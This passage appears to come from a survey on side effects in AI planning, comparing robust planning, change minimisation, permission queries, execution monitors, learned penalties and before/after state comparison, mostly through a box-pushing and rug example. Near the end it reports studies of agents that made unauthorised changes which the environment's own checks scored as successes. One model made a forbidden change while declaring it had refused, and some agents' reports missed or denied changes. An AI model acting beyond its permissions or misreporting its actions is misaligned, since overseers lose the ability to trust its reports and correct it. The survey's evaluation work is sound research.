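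R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ),

where the sum runs over the candidate models Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal.

Suppose a modeler adds fluents for the rug, the battery and a few other things to the box-pushing model, and marks five doubts. The battery is full at the start.

- Pushing may require a full battery.
- Going to another cell may leave the battery less than full.
- Pushing the box into A2 or A3 may dirty the rug.
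- Going to another cell may switch on the ceiling light.
- Pushing may switch on the robot's cooling fan.

There are 2⁵ = 32 candidate models, and with equal weights each has a probability of 1/32. The four-move plan starts with a *go* and continues with pushes, so it fails only if both battery marks are real. That happens in 8 of the 32 models. The plan reaches the goal in the other 24, so its robustness is 24/32, or 0.75. If the author thinks there is a 90% chance that pushing needs a full battery, robustness drops to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

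With equal weights, the six-move plan also scores 0.75, because it also starts with a *go*. The rug mark affects neither score, since the goal is only to have the box in A4. The four-move plan dirties the rug in 12 of the 32 models, and all 12 count as successes. If the goal also requires a clean rug, the four-move plan's robustness falls to 12/32, or 0.375, while the six-move plan stays at 0.75. A planner that maximises robustness would then choose the six-move plan.

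An example from Nguyen and colleagues has the same feature. Their robot carries balls between rooms, and the modeller isn't sure whether anyone has cleaned its gripper, so picking up a ball has the possible effect of making the ball dirty. If the goal is only to move the balls, this possible effect doesn't lower a plan's robustness. In one of their experiments, a satellite may have a faulty lens, which does lower robustness because the satellite's goal is to take good pictures.

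Robust plans often contain backup steps. In a logistics experiment, each brand of robot had a 70% chance of being unable to load heavy containers. Retrying with the same brand didn't help, because a brand either could load them or couldn't. A plan that tried k brands succeeded with probability 1 − 0.7^k. With five brands available, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 48 actions to 66. DARLING's filter would discard such backups as redundant, so robust planning is safer on this point.

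#### Counting risks and failures

*Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (Garland and Lesh, 2002) describes an earlier method that does not use probabilities. The modeller states which parts of the model are complete, for example that going to another cell never moves the box. An algorithm then works backwards through the plan and lists its risks. A plan that is valid in the model can have two kinds of risk: an action may have an unlisted precondition, or it may undo something that a later action or the goal needs. If a valid plan has no risks and the model's only faults are omissions, the plan is certain to reach its goal. In an experiment on the order of actions, about 77% of all plans succeeded, compared with about 88% of the tenth with the fewest risks.

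This method would favour the route across the rug. If the modeller states only that no action changes which cells touch, the four-move plan has five risks, because each of its four actions may have an unlisted precondition and the opening *go* may disturb the box. The six-move plan has seven risks, since it has two more actions. None of these risks concerns the rug, because no later action needs it to be clean.

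*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents DeFault, a planner that searches for plans that fail in few candidate models. In 629 cases, one version found a better plan than a planner that ignored the model's incompleteness, and in 155 it found a worse one. But it solved only 1,075 problems, compared with 1,751 for the other planner. In one test domain, an agent collects treasure, and trolls under some of the bridges may take it. DeFault favours routes that avoid those bridges because losing the treasure would make the plan fail. If the trolls instead robbed other travellers whenever the agent crossed, the plan would still succeed, so DeFault would not favour another route.

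All these scores depend on the real model being among the candidates. The original box-pushing model has no marks, so it has only one candidate. The four-move plan succeeds in that candidate, so its robustness is 1. A modeller who marks five doubts gets a lower score than one who marks none, so an overseer who compares robustness scores without looking at the marks could reward overconfidence.

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) addresses features that the designer left out of the model. Its algorithm uses records of people doing the task to search for candidate models, then finds the plan most likely to succeed across them. When the researchers tested it on models with features removed, it raised the success rate without adding much to plan cost. It might help with the rug if the people in the records had pushed their boxes around it.

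### Leaving the world as it was

Klassen and colleagues start from a different problem, in which the model is accurate but the goal says too little. They convert the avoidance of side effects into ordinary planning with costs. To find the plan that changes the fewest fluents, the conversion works as follows:

1. The robot's usual actions cost nothing and remain available until the plan reaches its goal.
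2. A special *end* action then prevents any further moves.
3. For every fluent outside the goal, the planner has to add one bookkeeping action. If the fluent has its original value, this action is free. If the fluent has changed, it costs 1.

The planner therefore prefers the plan with the fewest fluent side effects. In the original box-pushing model, both plans have 3, as counted earlier. If the model has a fluent for a dirty rug and the push actions affect it, the four-move plan has 4 side effects and the six-move plan still has 3. The planner then chooses the six-move plan, which keeps the rug clean. It would choose that route even if it took sixty moves, because moves are not counted.

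This method considers only the final state. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, give the example of someone who leaves the front door open while buying groceries and locks it on returning. To discourage this, a planner can count the changes that exist after each step and add up the counts. In the box-pushing task, however, this sum favours the rug route. The total, excluding the change that the goal requests, is 13 for the four-move plan and 19 for the six-move plan, because the longer plan keeps things out of place for more steps. Adding a fluent for dirt raises the four-move total only to 16.

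#### The truck and the animals

Some changes matter more than others, so Klassen and colleagues also count what a plan prevents other agents from doing. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could reach some goal before the plan was carried out but cannot afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's own way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way exists. The planner needs a list of the goals or plans to protect, and it can weight them, for instance by how likely each is to come up next.

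The leaking truck's direct route has a goal score of 3. The better plan, which puts only the wood out of reach, has a goal score of 1, but its policy score is 2 because the raccoon also can't follow its original path to the fountain.

The table shows results for four of the twelve test problems. The two middle columns give the numbers of changed fluents, blocked plans and blocked goals, in that order. In the last two columns, the planner minimised the quantity in the heading.

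| Problem | Ordinary planning | Fewest changed fluents | Blocked plans | Blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 17 / 3 / 3 | 13 / 3 / 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor tiles A | 6 / 4 / 0 | 2 / 3 / 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor tiles C | 5 / 8 / 1 | 1 / 5 / 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Storage C | 14 / 3 / 2 | 10 / 3 / 0 | 3 | 0 |

Minimising change is a poor substitute for considering who is affected. It left the truck blocking all three goals, and in the Floor tiles A problem it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals directly worked much better but took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

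#### Oil without a fluent

If the truck's model has no fluent for oil, then in the model driving across a cell leaves nothing behind, and the animals can still go anywhere. The cleaning action has no effect either, so it only makes a plan longer. Every route to the factory, including the direct one, has a goal score of 0. An overseer who reads the score will conclude that the direct route harms nobody, although in reality it blocks all three goals.

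Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a representation rich enough to show, for example, whether a vase is broken. But a richer representation makes planning slower. When they added two irrelevant copies of every object to one storage problem, converting it took about 50 seconds instead of about 1. They attribute the increase to a simple implementation that future work might improve.

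The choice of goals to protect also matters. A planner that only keeps a resident's goals achievable may still dirty the rug, because the resident can clean it. Klassen and colleagues also warn that protecting the listed goals could lead a robot to disrupt goals that nobody listed.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) develops the approach of minimising changed fluents. It too adds a penalty for each fluent whose final value differs from its initial one, so it also fails to account for oil.

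### Asking what may change

An agent can also ask the user about particular changes. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a situation into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it hasn't been told about. The agent leaves the unknown features unchanged unless the user says it may change them.

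Asking about everything would be tedious, so the agent works out which questions could matter:

1. It finds the best plan on the assumption that it may change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the plan changes.
2. It locks some of those features, finds the best plan again, and notes any new features that this plan changes.
3. It repeats this for other combinations until no new features appear. It never asks about a feature that no best plan would change.
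4. From the remaining features, it chooses up to k to ask about in a single query.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest path crosses a clean carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving a box. The procedure finds that the carpet, one door and two boxes are worth asking about. It leaves out a third box and another door because the robot would never need to disturb them.

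The agent chooses its query using *regret*, which is how much worse it does after one query than it would have done after a better one. Suppose the box-pushing robot can ask one question and has three routes. The first takes four moves and dirties the rug, the second takes six and wakes a cat, and the third takes ten and disturbs nothing.

If the robot asks about the rug, the worst case is that it must keep the rug clean but was allowed to wake the cat. It then makes ten moves instead of six, a regret of 4. If it asks about the cat, the worst case is that it must not wake the cat but was allowed to dirty the rug. It then makes ten moves instead of four, a regret of 6. The robot should therefore ask about the rug, because that question has the smaller worst-case regret.

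Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finds a query with the smallest possible worst-case regret. In simulations with ten carpets, it did as well as checking every possible query and took less time. The agent leaves every feature alone until it has permission to change it, so a poor query makes the agent less efficient but doesn't affect safety.

Permission can also have conditions. A user might allow the robot to open a door only if it closes the door before it finishes. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* extends the method to cases where the robot starts without a safe plan. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

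The safety guarantee assumes that the agent's model is complete except for the user's preferences. In the original box-pushing model, the task implies that every feature may change, so the robot has nothing to ask and pushes the box across the rug. A record of its questions would show that it had permission for every change it predicted.

### Comparing the methods on the rug

The methods differ in how much someone has to write down before the robot will avoid the rug.

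| Method | What someone has to write down | Route once that is written |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising robustness | That pushing may dirty the rug, and that the goal includes a clean rug | Six moves |
| Minimising changed fluents | That pushing dirties the rug | Six moves |
| Preserving others' plans | That pushing dirties the rug, and a resident's plan that needs it clean | Six moves |
| Asking permission | That pushing dirties the rug | Six moves, or four if the user agrees |

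If the model has no fluent for the rug, nothing in these methods makes a planner avoid it. When two plans tie, a planner that breaks ties by length will choose the four-move plan.

Minimising change and asking permission require the least foresight from the modeller, because they treat a predicted change as unwelcome until someone approves it. The modeller only has to describe what pushing does, not decide whether a dirty rug matters. Robust planning requires that decision, but it can account for effects that the modeller only suspects. A planner could combine the methods, for example by treating every possible effect as real and asking about the ones that its best plans would cause.

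### Language models that propose missing fluents

Language models could suggest things that the modeller didn't think of. So far, researchers have mostly used them to find what a goal requires. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes a system that adds preconditions and effects to its model when planning fails. The four-move plan doesn't fail, so it would never trigger these additions. The survey also recommends generating several candidate models. It would make sense to put marks where the candidates differ, though all of them might omit the rug.

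*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose objects, attributes and effects that a household robot's model lacks. When told to serve a hot veggie burger, the robot compares the request with its model to find which objects and facts are missing. The language model then proposes hypotheses, for example about where the burger might be. The planner adds actions to test these hypotheses, and a vision-language model evaluates the results. Testing the proposals is better than trusting them because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, a robot can still carry out a plan when a predicted effect is wrong.

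However, the system generates only hypotheses relevant to the task, which keeps their number manageable but also excludes the rug. The request to move the box to A4 mentions a box and a cell, and the model already has both, so nothing prompts a hypothesis about dirt.

Other systems create the whole vocabulary. *SkillWrapper* (2025) invents predicates for planning with a robot's skills, and includes a proof that any correct model it learns is complete. Complete here means that whenever some sequence of skills reaches a goal, the model contains a corresponding plan that also reaches it, which can be true even if the model doesn't represent a rug.

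*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write both the predicates and the actions of a domain model from short descriptions. A program revises the domain model until at least one planner can solve a sample problem, or until the program reaches a limit on attempts. Planners could solve 95% of the test problems in the finished domain models made with DeepSeek-v4-flash, and 93% in those made with GPT-5-mini.

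Finding a plan is weak evidence that the model isn't missing any effects. In a domain called Movie, the generated models lacked about 15% of the effects in the reference model, yet planners solved every test problem. The missing effects may have been unimportant, but a program that stops when it finds a plan can't check whether they were.

A language model might do better if someone asked it what each action could damage, without mentioning the goal. In household tests by Farag and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro recognised nearly all unsafe actions when given descriptions of them one at a time, which gives some reason for hope. But those descriptions already contained the hazardous details, and here the model would have to identify a rug that nobody had mentioned.

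It would probably also propose many effects that never occur. Forty independent proposals would define about a trillion candidate models, and a user would soon tire of forty questions. Zhang and colleagues' pruning method would help, because the robot would ask only about effects that one of its best plans might cause.

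## Detecting and learning about side effects outside the model

Even when people have thought carefully about a domain model, the clearest evidence that it omits an effect is the effect itself, such as a dirty rug. Several methods look for this evidence while a plan runs or after it finishes, and some use it to change the robot's later behaviour.

### Execution monitoring

An execution monitor compares the fluents that the domain model predicts with those that the sensors report. If it had a sensor for the bomb's location, it would detect the bomb leaving the room on Dennett's wagon, but it would not detect dirt on a rug that the model leaves out.

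Most monitors are meant to keep the task on track. Klassen and colleagues propose that a monitor should also track which side effects have happened or might happen. They don't specify a method, but a simple one would be to compare the current fluents with those at the start of the plan and report the fluent side effects so far. This would catch harms that the model predicts correctly, but it would also raise some false alarms.

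| Event | Comparison with the prediction | Comparison with the start |
|---|---|---|
| The wagon takes the bomb out of the room | Alarm | Alarm |
| The truck leaks oil, which its model predicts | No alarm | Alarm |
| The box-pushing robot finishes in A4 | No alarm | Alarm, though this is harmless |
| The box dirties the rug | No alarm | No alarm |

Newer monitors use cameras and language models, but many still check a fixed list of facts. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics* (2025) describes a robot that builds a scene graph, a record of objects and the relations between them, and updates it as each skill runs. If the robot tries to insert a peg and the graph still shows it "on" the hole instead of "inside" it, the skill has failed. The graph would not show a scratch on the table, because a scratch doesn't change any of these relations.

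*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) applies the idea to ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation. A language model compares the predicted change with what the agent observed, and if they differ, it can propose a hidden rule for the agent to test. This way, an agent could learn about an effect missing from its model, but the comparison covers only rooms, doors, the agent's belongings, the locations of objects and two kinds of message.

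A monitor that judges images directly could in principle detect dirt on a rug. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (Shi, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a robot arm and a wheeled robot. It regularly sends camera frames to a vision-language model, which assesses progress and safety, and halts the robot if something looks wrong. On the hardest tasks, the arm succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative system, and the wheeled robot succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 37.5%. The system also had a more elaborate memory, so the monitor may account for only part of the improvement. These success rates count finished tasks and don't measure whether the robots avoided damage.

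For commands to household devices and online services, the system relies on each command's return code. Return codes would not have helped in the file-moving example, where every command reported success.

An alarm is useful only if the robot can respond to it safely. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, give the example of a robot on a pavement that slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If its planning model ignores sliding, a robot that slides will have to work out a new plan while standing in the street. They propose planning with the full model wherever the robot might end up in a place where replanning is dangerous, but a person has to identify those places first.

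### Learning a penalty

When a robot's sensors miss the harm, a person may still be able to report it. Saisubramanian and colleagues use such reports in three steps:

1. The robot collects data on which actions cause side effects, from a person or by trying things out.
2. A program learns from the data to predict a penalty for each action, including in situations the data didn't cover.
3. The robot makes a new plan, using its original reward and the learned penalty.

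The robot considers only plans that do the assigned task well enough, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. The threshold depends on the user's *slack*, the most task performance that the robot may give up to reduce side effects. Keeping task performance and the penalty separate avoids having to convert, say, minutes into cleaning costs, and leaves the original task reward unchanged.

#### The slack for the rug

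The method solves the task twice to find the smallest slack that avoids the side effect completely. The box-pushing task normally takes four moves. If the method forbids every push onto A2 or A3, the best remaining plan takes six, so the slack is 2. If carpet covered the whole floor, no plan would remain, the slack would be infinite, and the user would have to choose a finite one.

With a slack of 1, the robot crosses the rug no matter how large the penalty is, because no clean plan takes five moves or fewer. With a slack of 2, it takes the clean route even to avoid a penalty of 0.01. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method will use up the whole slack for a tiny improvement. They also limit it to side effects that are undesirable but not critical to safety, since a method that puts the task first would protect people poorly.

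The calculation is simple, but the way the method spends the slack causes trouble. It doesn't treat the slack as a budget for the whole plan. In each state, it permits an action only if the resulting loss in task value is at most

η = (1 − γ)δ,

where δ is the slack and γ is the discount factor, which makes later moves count for less. With γ = 0.95, as in their experiments, the four-move plan costs about 3.71 and the six-move plan about 5.30. The slack is then 1.59, and the allowance at each step is about 0.08. But pushing the box from A1 to B1 instead of A2 costs about 1.67 more, so the rule forbids the first push of the clean route. The slack would have to be above 33 to permit it, although a robot that kept moving forever would cost only 20.

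Srivastava and colleagues, who include two of the earlier method's inventors, demonstrated the problem on a strip of four cells. The robot could avoid dirtying the rug by wrapping the box, which would use all 5 units of slack. The earlier method never wrapped the box, even with a perfect model of the penalties. Their own method, which lets the robot use all the slack at once, always wrapped it.

This is hard to reconcile with the good results that Saisubramanian and colleagues reported. Perhaps the clean routes in their tests were hardly longer than the others, since avoiding damage barely changed the cost of the task.

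#### Kinds of feedback

Those tests used two tasks on 15-by-15 grids: pushing a box over surfaces it might damage, and driving a car that splashes water if it goes through puddles fast. The researchers compared several kinds of feedback, with an idealised source of answers standing in for the person.

| Feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The robot asks about random actions, and the person states the exact penalty | People rarely know an exact penalty |
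| Strict approval | The person rejects every harmful action | The robot can't tell mild harm from severe harm |
| Lenient approval | The person rejects only severely harmful actions | The robot doesn't learn about mild harm |
| Corrections | The person watches, stops the robot and names a better action | Somebody has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | The person does the task, and the robot treats every difference from its own plan as harmful | The robot learns nothing about situations the person didn't reach |
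| Exploration | The robot tries random actions and receives penalties | The robot may do damage unless it explores in a simulator |

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval also reduced the damage considerably after 500 queries. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them didn't always help. Exploration worked within a reasonable number of attempts, probably because the robot stayed near its usual route, where it needed the information. Strict approval became less useful when every route did some damage, because the robot couldn't identify the least harmful one.

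*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets the robot choose which kind of feedback to request, based on how much effort each kind takes and how likely the person is to respond. It assumes that any feedback is immediate and accurate. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* warns that real feedback may be delayed, biased or both. In the date-format example, the feedback is delayed because invoices stop only after the next release. By then, the coding agent may have made hundreds of other edits.

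#### What the robot needs before it can learn

A side effect outside the model is discovered only when it first causes harm or when someone foresees it. Requiring a person's approval could in principle save even the first rug, because the person can reject a push before it happens. But a person asked whether push(A1, A2) is acceptable has to remember the rug, just like the manager who approves the plan. Exploring in a simulator avoids damage to a real rug, but a designer must have included the rug in the simulator and set a penalty for damaging it.

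The robot must also receive data about the harm. If a person supplies the penalty, the robot doesn't need to detect the dirt itself, but it must still detect the conditions that lead to dirt, such as the type of floor. If its features don't include those conditions, it gets conflicting penalties for what looks like the same action, as happened when the researchers removed surface type from the features. More feedback wouldn't fix this, because feedback only attaches penalties to existing features. Persistent contradictions could at least alert an engineer that a feature is missing.

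### Changing the room instead of the robot

A person who knows about the rug can also protect it directly, whatever the robot's features are. Companies already adapt buildings to robots: Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare. Saisubramanian and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for reducing side effects:

1. The robot plans its task and shows the person some sample runs.
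2. The person estimates the damage. If it is above what they tolerate, they choose the change to the room with the greatest net benefit, which is the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change.
3. The robot plans again in the changed room. If it can't do the task within its slack, or the damage doesn't fall, the person undoes the change and tries another.

In the box-pushing test, the penalty is 5 for a dirty rug, 0.4 per unit of area for removing a rug, and 0.2 per unit of area for covering it with a protective sheet. For a two-cell rug, the net benefit is 4.2 for removal and 4.6 for the sheet, so the user should choose the sheet. Blocking off the rug has the same penalty as the sheet but forces the robot onto the six-move route, so the user would have to allow a slack of 2.

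At most five sample runs were needed to find a change that prevented the damage, with no slack. Learning from feedback failed in the same test because the clean route required more slack than was allowed and the robot lacked the necessary features. Changing the room also helped when every route crossed a rug. In a driving test with potholes, ten sample runs were enough if the person could evaluate every available change, such as filling potholes or lowering speed limits. Evaluating only four of the changes reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

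The procedure is never worse than leaving the room alone, provided the person estimates the damage correctly. But it protects only what the person thinks of, and only in rooms the person can alter. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that permanent changes may interfere with other tasks or cause new side effects.

### When the harm depends on the whole sequence

Feedback on single actions can miss harm that builds up. For example, a car's passenger may tolerate occasional splashes but not frequent ones. Srivastava and colleagues also studied a version with a rug, where dirtying up to 25% of the rug is mild and dirtying more is severe.

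Suppose the rug has eight cells, and the total penalty is 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe damage. Dirtying one or two cells is mild damage, so the penalty is 5 in either case. If each push onto a clean cell adds the same penalty *p*, one push requires p = 5 and two pushes require 2p = 5, so no value of *p* satisfies both. A person who approves pushes one at a time has a similar problem, because the third push makes the damage severe but on its own looks just like the first.

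The method uses complete runs that someone has labelled as harmless, mild or severe to build a finite state controller, a machine with a handful of nodes. The controller reads a few facts about each step, such as whether the car was going fast through a puddle, and moves from node to node. Its last move determines the predicted severity of the run. The nodes serve as the memory that the robot's model lacks. The planner adds the current node to the robot's state, so it can distinguish a robot that has already dirtied two cells from one that has dirtied none. It then looks for the best plan that stays within the slack and keeps each kind of side effect below a limit set by the user.

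The controller correctly classified 91.4% of new box-pushing runs with eight nodes and 75 training runs, but only 67% with four nodes. In 10,000 simulated runs, a robot that ignored side effects did severe damage 95% of the time. The earlier method with learned penalties hardly changed that rate. The new method prevented all damage once the slack reached 20% of the task's normal cost, but found no acceptable plan at 15%.

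Someone still has to choose which facts the controller reads. If puddles aren't among them, the controller can't count them. In a real house, someone would also have to inspect the rug after each training run and accept that some runs would leave it dirty.

### Comparing the world before and after

Software can detect some side effects. A program can copy a database before an agent starts work, copy it again afterwards, and list every difference, without using the agent's plan or log.

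*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents this way on 224 office tasks in replicas of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. For each task, the testers list the changes that should occur and the fields to ignore, such as timestamps. Any other added, deleted or altered record counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task.

A full comparison directly tests the planning convention that whatever an action doesn't mention stays the same. In the airline example, where cancelling a parent's reservation also releases a child's seat, Soteria's checks miss the loss. A full comparison would list the seat even if nobody had thought about linked bookings.

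A replica can reveal a harm only if it copies the part of the world where the harm occurs. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to their evaluation, so their replicas don't need to reproduce them. An agent that moved a meeting correctly but sent a hundred people an unwanted message could therefore pass.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) would be more likely to catch the message, because it examines the agent's actions. It extracts every successful change the agent made through its email, calendar and ticket tools, and compares these with a list of what the user authorised. Eleven models achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included something unauthorised. The figure drops to 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks, in which any change before asking the user counts as a violation. But this method would miss the child's seat, because the agent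 made only one call, which was authorised, and the booking system caused the side effect.

#### Damage that other checks scored as success

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared full copies of a simulated company's database over 2,128 runs of nine models. In the main task, an agent must wait for a board's approval before carrying out a change. The test environment already checked whether an incident had been reopened and whether the change still had the right status. In 21 of 58 runs with damage, the agent left the status alone but altered something else without permission, such as the change's description or implementation plan. The environment's own checks scored all 21 runs as successes.

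The comparison also showed that one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while declaring that it had refused. The other models mostly did not hide the damage they did. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, found that in at least a fifth of the harmful trials, agents using small models gave no usable report of what they had done, usually because they reached their turn limit first. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change.

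One comparison that finds no damage is weak evidence, because none of Khurdi's tasks led to damage every time. The most capable model he tested, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the main task, so a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time. It would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so these figures don't show how often damage happens in ordinary use.

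A list of differences is also little help in judging how bad they are. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 cases that it should have left alone. This was scored as low severity because the score depends on the kind of change, regardless of how many records are affected.

#### Rooms and rollback

Nobody can copy the complete state of a room. Photographs of the floor before and after the four-move plan would probably show the dirt, if the camera covered the rug and the comparison wasn't limited to objects and their positions. They would also show shifted shadows and a cat that had moved. A database comparison can ignore timestamps by name, but a person or an image model would have to judge which differences in a photograph matter.

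Another advantage of software is that restoring a saved copy can sometimes undo the harm. *Planarian* (2026) argues that agents need to be able to roll back their environment after a mistake, such as deleting required files or writing the wrong data to a database. But rolling back a database doesn't recall a message that an agent has already sent. Khurdi makes a similar point about the board's approval. Someone can reset the altered record, but the agent will still have acted without permission.
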